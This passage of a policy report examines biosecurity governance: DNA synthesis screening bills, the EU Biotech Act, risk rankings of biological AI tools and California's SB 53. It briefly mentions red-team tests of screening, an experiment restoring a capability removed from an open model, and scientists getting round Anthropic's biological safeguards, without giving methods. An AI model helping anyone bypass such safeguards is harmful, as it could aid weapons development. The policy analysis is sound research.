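Sentinel Bio's work is partly research and partly a campaign. The model counts as research because it could have shown that partial coverage was useless, and its makers offer it on request. The 80% figure is a campaign goal, which the strategy describes as "more of a target than a threshold". The strategy calls advocacy for legislation essential, and two of Sentinel Bio's co-founders signed the open letter. In November, Monrad and colleagues wrote of a "campaign for global synthesis screening" and thanked supporters inside and outside government for NSTM-6.

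This is not improper, and the authors disclose where they work and several of the projects they fund. But Sentinel Bio also pays for research that the campaign uses, including RAND's cost-benefit study for the EU. Some of the evidence is also hard to check. The strategy relies partly on red-team studies that their authors left unpublished to avoid exposing weaknesses, and it acknowledges that people disputed the methods of a public study from 2025. Officials who want to rely on the unpublished results should ask to see them in confidence.

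No known document shows that the strategy influenced either bill. It came too late to influence S. 3741, and the main duties in H.R. 10197 were common proposals by then.

### Large firms, small firms and foreign suppliers

Some policymakers worry about regulatory capture, meaning that established companies might use the rules to keep out competitors. Hopkins considers this a real risk. Hovde and colleagues reply that economies of scale already keep newcomers out of the bulk market, and that smaller firms mostly make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Their argument is good for specialist firms but weaker for a newcomer trying to sell cheap DNA in bulk, where margins are thin.

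Checking customers is the main screening expense for small suppliers. The Institute for Progress strategy cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. A human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%. S. 3741 would allow faster review for established institutions, exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and offer suppliers technical help. But it has no exemption for small companies, and a start-up would face the same maximum damages as a multinational.

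Foreign competition is the hardest of the three problems. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology firms increasingly buy cheap bulk DNA from China, where only one supplier had attested to following the US framework. The usual reply is that foreign companies will comply to keep their American customers. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) made this argument to the Washington Examiner's conservative readers two weeks after the bill appeared. Hopkins estimates that the United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, which gives suppliers a strong incentive to comply. The strategy cites a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

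This should work for companies that want regular American business. It is less likely to work for a small overseas seller with no American assets, because a US court would struggle to collect damages from it. S. 3741 also places the duty on the seller, so a privately funded American who bought from a foreign supplier that ignored the law would not be breaking it. The bill contains no checks on imports.

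### Where the bills stand

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10197 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill is known to have advanced since, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, lists no committee work on the House bill. The House committee has examined the subject before, in a December 2025 hearing on AI and biosecurity (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). But Legis1, a legislative news service, reported in September that members of the House biotechnology caucus would not push new legislation before the end of the year.

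Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. NTI already hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress.

A voluntary alternative, H.R. 3029, has got further. It passed the House on 21 July 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill would have NIST develop screening standards with industry and researchers. In *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee promotes it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The bill's progress suggests that agreement on standards is easier to get than agreement on penalties, but it does not prove that a majority of the House opposes compulsory screening, on which the House has not voted.

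States could act sooner, and legislators in New York and California have introduced screening bills. The open letter encouraged states to consider requirements based on existing guidelines. Jason Gammack, who heads Ansa and signed the letter, warned in The Scientist that rules that differed from state to state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### The EU Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, six weeks before the senators introduced S. 3741. Hopkins reports that the act would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU.

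| | S. 3741 | EU Biotech Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Those selling to customers in the US | Those making or selling in the EU |
| Who checks them | A national system under the Commerce Department | Member states |
| How | Audits and random red-team tests | Audits based on risk |
| Maximum penalty for a company | $750,000 in damages | 5% of annual global revenue |
| Stage in early December 2026 | In committee | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 |

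The European penalty would be higher than the US one for any company with global revenue above $15 million, and could be many times higher for a large company. But enforcement would depend on 27 governments, so a supplier in a country with few inspectors could face much less scrutiny than competitors selling to the same customers.

The European proposal has a political advantage because screening is one part of a larger package. The Institute for Progress strategy describes that package as largely deregulatory, so companies that dislike the screening rules may still want the rest. ARI's briefing paper calls the package a "must-pass" bill. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and they could change the screening provisions.

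The evidence that think tanks shaped the Commission's proposal is much weaker than the evidence for NSCEB's influence on S. 3741. RAND published its study of the costs and benefits of EU screening in 2026, after the Commission had made its proposal, so the published version could inform only the negotiations. Think tanks could make submissions to the Commission's public consultation, but no known Commission document credits a submission with the screening rules. The proposal's text resembles what biosecurity groups had wanted for years only in general terms, which is weak evidence of influence. American advocates soon used the proposal in their own campaign. ARI's briefing paper cites it, along with the UK government's statement that it would consider compulsory screening, as evidence of international progress.

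## Ranking biological AI tools by risk

DNA order screening starts only when someone orders DNA, so a government that wants to act earlier has to consider the AI tools that produce the designs, which far outnumber leading chatbots. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) ranked these tools by risk. In February 2026 RAND published a way to rate the dangerous changes that such tools might help someone make. The same month, researchers from Johns Hopkins, RAND and several universities proposed controls on the most sensitive training data.

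### Over a thousand tools and few safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of just over 360 models had safeguards such as filtered training data or limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

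Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026) gives almost the same result from a larger count. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% have safeguards. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier chatbots. Among the other models, only 1.4% have safeguards, which is fewer than 20 models. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented pre-release risk assessment.

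Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of these details from research papers, then checked by hand every biological model that appeared to have safeguards. This check would catch models wrongly listed as having safeguards, but not safeguards that the language model missed or the paper left out, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Many biological tools could do little harm and need no safeguards, which makes the 3% figure less alarming than it sounds. It would be more useful to know how many of the dangerous tools have safeguards and whether those safeguards work, which Epoch AI did not assess.

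Most of the models come from universities, although companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable. About 58% have public code for running them, and 23% have open weights, the learned parameters that let others use a model without retraining it. Fewer than 4% are available only through an interface that the developer controls.

Halstead explains why this makes regulation difficult. A handful of companies produce the leading chatbots, but many research groups in different countries make biological tools, so self-regulation is less likely to work and compliance is harder to check. A threshold based on computing power may also miss risky biological tools. Epoch AI found that the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI, and that a lack of good data seems to limit progress more than a lack of computing power. *The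 Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* cites research that found the EU's AI Act also does not easily accommodate specialised models.

About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an existing model, and 58 of these build on a single family of protein models. A regulator could therefore affect many later tools by persuading a few developers to add safeguards, but only if those safeguards survive adaptation.

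### How the Global Risk Index sorts tools

RAND Europe and CLTR built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to identify which tools deserve attention first. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe (Zakaria, 2026), describes six steps. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and predicting pathogens' properties. It then searched for tools and found 1,131 from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107, but the difference does not affect the ratings, which cover only the 57 state-of-the-art tools the team shortlisted.

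The team then surveyed the field, including when and where developers released the tools and where each tool might fit in the steps towards an attack. They also assessed each of the 57 tools on two dimensions, which were the capabilities that might help an attacker and the tool's combined maturity and availability. They then used a composite score to place each tool in one of three levels.

| Level | Tools | Share of the 57 |
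|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, Red means high concern and Amber means a tool needs case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Manlangit and colleagues report that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category.

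Zakaria's presentation does not identify the scorers or give the scale or the cut-offs between levels. This example uses an invented tool and scale to show how such a method works. Suppose a university builds a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus. Scorers give it one score from 1 to 5 for capability and another for maturity and availability, then multiply the two. A product of 16 or more means recommended action, 10 to 15 means consider action, and anything lower means no immediate action.

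| Situation | Capability | Maturity and availability | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university has published a paper but no code | 4 | 2 | 8 | No immediate action |
| It offers the tool to approved users only | 4 | 3 | 12 | Consider action |
| It lets anyone download the tool | 4 | 5 | 20 | Recommended action |
| Anyone can download it, but a second scorer rates its capability lower | 3 | 5 | 15 | Consider action |

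The tool moves from the lowest level to the highest without any change in what it can do. This is reasonable for judging present danger, but it could mislead an official who reads the lowest level as "harmless". A powerful unreleased tool might need more urgent attention than an open one, because its developer can still decide not to release it.

Most Red tools were open, as expected given that availability is part of the score. More informatively, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that capability and accessibility were not correlated among the 57 tools. Developers of the more worrying tools were apparently no more careful about access than other developers. But with so few tools, even a measured correlation of zero would be consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.26 in either direction, so the analysis could have missed a modest tendency towards caution.

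The 13 Red tools are about 1% of all the tools the team found, but some of the tools it did not score could also be dangerous.

### RAND's scores for changes and actors

RAND's February 2026 method scores risk on two axes rather than starting with a list of tools, according to *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the RAND report. The first axis is how severe a biological modification would be, across five functions of viruses, such as which hosts they can infect. The second is the technical capability someone would need to make the change. The method also considers how far advances in AI reduce that requirement for less skilled people.

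Suppose one change to a virus would be catastrophic but only a large state laboratory could make it, while a trained specialist could make a second, less damaging change. If new AI tools let the specialist make the catastrophic change too, its risk score would rise even though the change itself was the same. An official could then look for the tools responsible and test whether they help that much.

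The RAND method addresses uplift more directly than the Global Risk Index does, since a tool's availability is a poor guide to who can use it well. The method could help a government decide which abilities to test for and which kinds of attacker to plan against. However, it requires someone to judge what a person of a given skill could achieve with AI. The chatbot trials showed that experts can misjudge this badly, even for beginners doing routine laboratory work.

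### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data that goes into the models. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely accessible, while new biological data still take money and expertise to produce. Data may therefore be one of the few things a government can still control. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in principle at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

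The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from the data. The controls become stricter at each level.

| Level | Type of data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
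| 3 | Traits that affect how viruses harm or spread among people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known viruses, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their code where the data is held instead of taking a copy, and they could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large-scale AI training.

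Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Before collecting data, a laboratory's lead researcher would use a simple tool to work out its level. An oversight committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline, and the researcher could appeal to an independent body. The board itself would review the most concerning kinds of experiment. The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as federal grantees, which would avoid the gap in the US policy on DNA screening. If Congress was slow to act, funders such as the National Institutes of Health could write a first version.

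The main evidence for data controls is that models do worse at virus-related tasks when developers leave viral data out of their training. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that training a model on measurements of what viruses do is more dangerous than training it on genetic sequences alone, but they acknowledge that some models predict viral traits from sequences only. If such models keep improving, the levels would need revision, and a government might have to restrict far more data than the authors intend.

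The three methods support different decisions.

| Method | What a government could do with it | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Choose which existing tools to test first and which developers to contact | Whether a particular attacker could use a tool |
| RAND's scoring tool | Decide which abilities to test for and which attackers to plan against | Which tools to restrict |
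| Biosecurity Data Levels | Restrict sensitive new data before anyone trains a model on them | What to do about data and models that are already public |

### Whether the ratings are reliable

A rating is of little use to a regulator if two competent people would rate the same tool differently. A simple test would be to have two teams score the same 57 tools separately. If both teams assigned levels at random in the index's proportions, they would still agree on about 38% of the tools, so agreement on 70% would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Zakaria's presentation reports no such test, and a government would need one before it imposed duties on a developer because of a Red rating.

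Even if the two teams agreed, their ratings could be wrong, because both might rely on the same optimistic paper. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that the field still lacks basic measurements of what biological models can do and how quickly that is changing. According to Zakaria, the index helps decide which tools should get a deeper assessment, and its designers do not present it as a substitute for such measurements. A rough ranking can be good enough for choosing which tools to assess, since a wrong Red rating leads only to an unnecessary test.

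The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. Epoch AI's count implies that researchers release more than 60 biology-related models a month, although it uses slightly wider categories than the index does.

Richard Moulange of CLTR told Transformer that people will soon send biological questions to AI agents, which will call on a set of narrow tools. Rating tools one at a time could miss what several Amber tools can do together.

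RAND has accepted part of this criticism, describing existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". It is developing a Risk Index Observatory that would update its ratings continuously. Automated searches would look for new tools, a language model would read their technical descriptions, and experts would review those that seemed most important. This should do more to keep the ratings current than to make them accurate, because developers choose what to include in the technical descriptions.

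The observatory would also give developers a calculator for assessing their own models. RAND says this would not amount to a safety certificate, and a developer who wanted to publish could choose flattering answers. But a careful university group could use the calculator before releasing a tool, when a warning is most useful.

### Naming the dangerous tools

The index does not name its 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a precaution, since a public list of Red tools would save an attacker the work of finding them. Epoch AI similarly removes information on safeguards from its public database and offers it on request to people with a legitimate interest.

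Keeping the tools' names secret makes the index harder to build on. At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues tried to find out which laws applied to the protein engineering tools the index had assessed. Without the names, they had to use a list from Epoch AI that lacked several influential models. They found no rule in the US or the UK that clearly applied to a protein design before someone tried to make the protein. That conclusion is plausible, but nobody outside the index team can check whether it holds for the tools that worried the team most.

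A public list would also let developers dispute their ratings and let other scientists find errors. For the observatory, RAND would publish summaries and give detailed assessments only to trusted governments. This would help officials but exclude the independent researchers best placed to challenge the scores, unless RAND gave some of them confidential access too. Developers could see their own ratings privately.

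Keeping the tools' names secret probably protects best against people with little expertise, because someone skilled enough to use a difficult biological model could also find it in the scientific literature. If AI agents make these tools easier to use, the names will become more sensitive.

### The dispute over open science

Most biologists share data and code so that others can check and extend their work, but this also makes dangerous tools hard to control. For the eight open Red tools, a government can fund defences or discourage more powerful versions, but it can't recall existing copies. Restrictions could still help control the other five.

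NTI has proposed managed access as an alternative to open release. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how developers could limit who uses a model. In August 2026, RAND listed protecting biological tools and datasets among nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. Axios noted in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that the same tools and datasets are behind some of the most exciting medical advances.

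The UK Government reported in July 2026 that the UK Health Security Agency uses AI-enabled biological tools to study drug-resistant tuberculosis and to predict whether strains of bird flu might jump to people. Predicting the properties of pathogens is one of the index's eight categories, so a blanket restriction on that category could weaken the surveillance used to detect outbreaks.

Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the damage to science by leaving most data unrestricted and lifting the controls during a serious outbreak. They also argue that data controls could make it safer to publish models, because fewer people would have the data needed to retrain a model to cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an experiment in which researchers restored part of an ability that a developer had tried to keep out of an open model. This strengthens the case for controlling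 the data at source, because it shows that filtering by individual developers is not enough. But the proposal applies only to new data, so its benefits would grow slowly.

The burden on researchers would begin sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI. They want public money to build a shared platform so that small laboratories are not excluded. They also report that committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to answer requests, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. The proposed deadlines and right of appeal are sensible responses, but both depend on a board with enough expert staff.

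Delay could lead to deaths if it slows work on a vaccine, and Bloomfield and colleagues' exemption would help only after an outbreak had started. The case for controls is therefore much stronger for the top levels, where there are few data and the possible harm is greatest, than for level 1, which could cover viral sequences that thousands of scientists use. Even strict American rules would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published similar data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that all the main research countries would eventually have to adopt the rules.

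### What governments have done with the advice

CLTR was advising the UK government on these tools before the index existed. In their March 2024 paper, Smith and colleagues called for regular government assessments of the tools. The index was in effect a first version of such an assessment, though CLTR and RAND Europe carried it out instead of a ministry.

In July 2026 the UK government of the time said it aimed to examine options for legislation to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". No bill had followed by early December. The word "capabilities" could cover agents and general chatbots as well as specialised tools, so a law based on it would not have to resemble the index's list of categories.

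The textual match is weak evidence of CLTR's influence. In the 2024 paper, CLTR had advised against regulation for the time being, so the government was considering a stronger measure than CLTR had requested at the time. The government's passage on legislation does not mention CLTR, RAND or the index. CLTR's seat on the government's engineering biology panel shows that they were in contact, but the July report also describes new work on AI and biology by the government's own AI Security Institute, which could have led officials to the same idea.

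Other parts of the July report are closer to the 2024 advice. The institute was due to publish a second report on what frontier AI models can do in biology. This partly matches the call for regular assessment, though CLTR had asked for assessments of specialised tools. UKRI, the national research funder, had also updated its expectations for research with a risk of misuse. Universities make most biological AI tools, so conditions on research funding might reach more developers than a law aimed at large AI companies would.

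There is better evidence that the index informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments had requested. The report repeats the index's figures of 23% and 61.5%. But this use was not independent, because people from CLTR and RAND had helped to write or review the report and were well placed to suggest the index.

Researchers have adopted the work more clearly than governments have. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index and started with search terms from RAND Europe and CLTR. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites both the index and RAND's scoring tool. No government is known to have adopted the scoring tool or the Biosecurity Data Levels.

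The planned observatory may make influence harder to trace. If officials use its restricted ratings to decide which developers to approach or which tools to test, the public may see the decision but not the rating behind it.

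## The California expert report and the law on frontier AI

The first US state laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with enormous computing power, so they exclude most specialised biological tools. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53, in September 2025, three months after receiving an expert report he had requested. The report's evidence on biological weapons came mainly from AI companies' tests of their own models, and the law largely leaves those companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

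### A veto and a request for evidence

In 2024 the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's *SB 1047*. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. It covered models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it that September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), he said legislators needed a fuller assessment of the risks before trying again.

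Newsom asked three people to lead that assessment: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wanted a scientific analysis of where the most advanced models were heading and "workable guardrails" for using them. In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft report for comment, then a final version for the governor and the legislature.

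The draft appeared in March 2025 and drew more than 60 responses. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June. It sets out principles and does not argue for or against any bill. That made the report easier to accept for a governor who had just vetoed a bill, but it also meant the experts never said whether California should be able to block a dangerous model.

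### Tobacco and the case for acting early

The report draws lessons from how governments handled earlier products. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in public the companies stressed the uncertainty. The first rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about a product's dangers and that someone independent should check what they disclose.

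Some people who commented on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco companies was unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports. The final version acknowledges that AI companies' motives may differ. The evidence also differs, because doctors in the 1950s could count deaths from smoking, but there are no known deaths from a biological weapon made with AI. The report's example from the energy industry is a closer comparison, since oil companies' scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately decades before most of the damage.

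When evidence is incomplete, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to consider forecasts, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harms that have already happened. They recommend concentrating on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that already posed by older technology. For biological weapons, marginal risk is close to uplift. Until the evidence is conclusive, they want policymakers to favour measures that produce more of it, such as disclosure and incident reports.

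The report illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which people know would cause great harm without having to see one explode. That example makes prediction look easier than it is for AI. The physics of a nuclear explosion is well understood, whereas the experts who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed. The approach is more convincing as a way to weigh evidence against the burden a rule imposes. Companies already hold most of the information that a disclosure rule would cover, so the burden is small and fairly weak evidence can justify it. Blocking a model's release is a much greater burden and needs better evidence. The report does not specify how much better, so it gives a state little help in deciding when disclosure is no longer enough.

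### What the final version added on biological weapons

Bommasani and colleagues added several paragraphs on evidence of risk when they revised the March draft. They write in the final version that evidence that AI increases weapons risks from novices had grown "even since the release of the draft". The table lists their main examples related to biology.

| Date | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
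| February 2025 | OpenAI rated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "Medium" | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Anthropic saw a substantial chance that its next model would need stronger safeguards against such weapons | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats | OpenAI |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test | SecureBio |
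| May 2025 | Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them | Anthropic |

Less of this was new than the wording suggests. The two February items predate the draft, and OpenAI's April statement repeated what the company had written about an earlier system. The clearest additions are the virology score and Anthropic's decision in May. Only the virology score came from outside the companies, and it measured knowledge rather than the ability to do the work.

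The new evidence made the report more urgent but does not seem to have changed its advice. In their list of changes, Bommasani and colleagues mention the evidence only under the introduction. The final version still lists biological attacks among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing, and notes that some experts think such risks are decades away while others expect serious harm within months.

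### Relying on the companies' own tests

The experts had good reason to use company evidence, because developers can test a model before release and without its usual safeguards, which few outsiders can do. A company also has little obvious reason to invent a danger that obliges it to pay for more safeguards. But a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, so companies have some incentive to issue one.

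The companies also choose the tests and thresholds and describe the results in their own terms. OpenAI's "Medium" and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales, so a legislator cannot use them to tell which model is more dangerous. ASL-3 is Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards, and the company applied it in May only as a precaution.

Bommasani and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They cite a 2024 index of major developers in which the average transparency score was 47% for risks and 31% for measures to reduce those risks. They also want companies to disclose how much access outside testers had, who paid them and what they were allowed to publish. Without those details, an outside test may appear more independent than it is.

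Legislators' evidence was little better. Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, but its results came out only after SB 53 had taken effect. The September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025) instead described a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and plan how to obtain them. The committee wrote that chatbots could help untrained attackers "at least in theory". It mentioned no comparison group that used only the internet, so the exercise provides little evidence about uplift.

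### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the draft report appeared. The original bill protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. On 9 July, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented these requirements as drawing on the report and quoted its sentence about growing weapons risks.

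The table compares the report with the law that Newsom signed.

| Subject | California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies disclose their data sources, safety and security practices, tests before release and effects in use | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments; no duty to disclose data sources or effects in use |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may also report |
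| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering contractors, and warnings about dangers that break no law | Covers employees who handle safety risks, including warnings of catastrophic danger; excludes contractors |
| Third-party assessment | Independent testing, with legal protection for the researchers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no duty to use any and no protection for researchers |
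| Which companies it covers | Do not rely on computing power alone; avoid general measures of company size | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |

The law follows the report most closely on incident reporting and least closely on outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, along with the protection for contractors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments confidential when they cover models used only internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

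Industry reactions also show that principles are much easier to agree with than duties. LAist, a news site, quoted a representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praising the draft report, but by September the association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

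### How the law treats biological weapons

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the ways this could happen, including a model giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

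The definition excludes information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion resembles the report's test of marginal risk, and it means companies don't have to treat every textbook fact as a danger. But it may be hard to apply to the kind of help Sophie Rose described to the House of Lords, where a chatbot works out why a beginner's experiment failed. Each fact in the chatbot's answer might be public even though no public source would have given the beginner the diagnosis.

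The law also does not cover specialised biological tools. Training Evo 2, the open genome model, took less than a fortieth of the computing power needed to reach California's threshold. Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models, but California did not copy it.

The reporting rule has a more serious gap, because the final law generally requires a report on a biological incident only if harm has resulted. Wiener's July version had covered "model-enabled" weapons threats. If the police arrested someone who had received dangerous help from a chatbot but had not yet used it, the developer would probably not have to tell the state. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that scientists had got round its biological safeguards, and that would probably not have been reportable either, because no harm is known to have followed. The expert report recommended a narrow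 definition, which keeps officials from receiving too many trivial reports. But for biological weapons, near misses are the most useful evidence, since the aim is to act before anyone is hurt.

### New York, Illinois and the results so far

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois restores part of what California removed by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits.

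*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a follow-up to the California report by some of the same people, credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. This claim is only partly convincing, because the California report noted in June 2025 that both states were already considering bills with safety protocols and yearly audits. California may have made such laws easier to pass without originating the idea.

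The laws have so far added little to public knowledge of biological risk. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models, and they can use those reports to comply. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These could contain new information about biology, but they are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office must publish its first anonymised report on incidents by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. No biological incident reported under SB 53 is publicly known, but that is weak evidence of how many dangerous requests companies have seen.

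### Disclosure without a limit

SB 53 makes a company publish its safety framework and follow it, but only lists the topics the framework must cover. A company could set a very high threshold for biological danger, release a model just below it and still comply with the law. It could also raise the threshold later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

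Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 met the paper's principles for governing AI only partially or vaguely, and questioned whether a disclosure law is adequate for catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for those protections, which makes the enforcement problem worse.

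Wiener replied that the bill turned AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties and struck "the right balance" between innovation and safety. The duties matter because a company now risks a penalty if it quietly abandons its framework or knowingly misleads the public about it. But making the promises binding does not show that they were strong enough.

In the follow-up, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They argue that companies have much of the expertise and that rules written too early could lock in bad policy, so the state should first collect evidence and build up its ability to check companies' claims. They accept that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it depends on the law producing useful evidence,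 which the narrow reporting rule makes less likely for biology.

Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one member of the advisory group works at OpenAI, and two writers have joined Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. They finished their contributions before moving, but the moves are still relevant to judging a defence of rules that leave so much to AI companies.

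California began to go further in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. Such standards could limit what companies may release, but they are still proposals.

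### How much the report changed

The report meets the standard for documented use. The governor requested it, the Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and Wiener rewrote his bill within weeks of publication. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that his office changed the bill so that it would "more closely align" with the report. The experts can also still reach officials, because one of the follow-up's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

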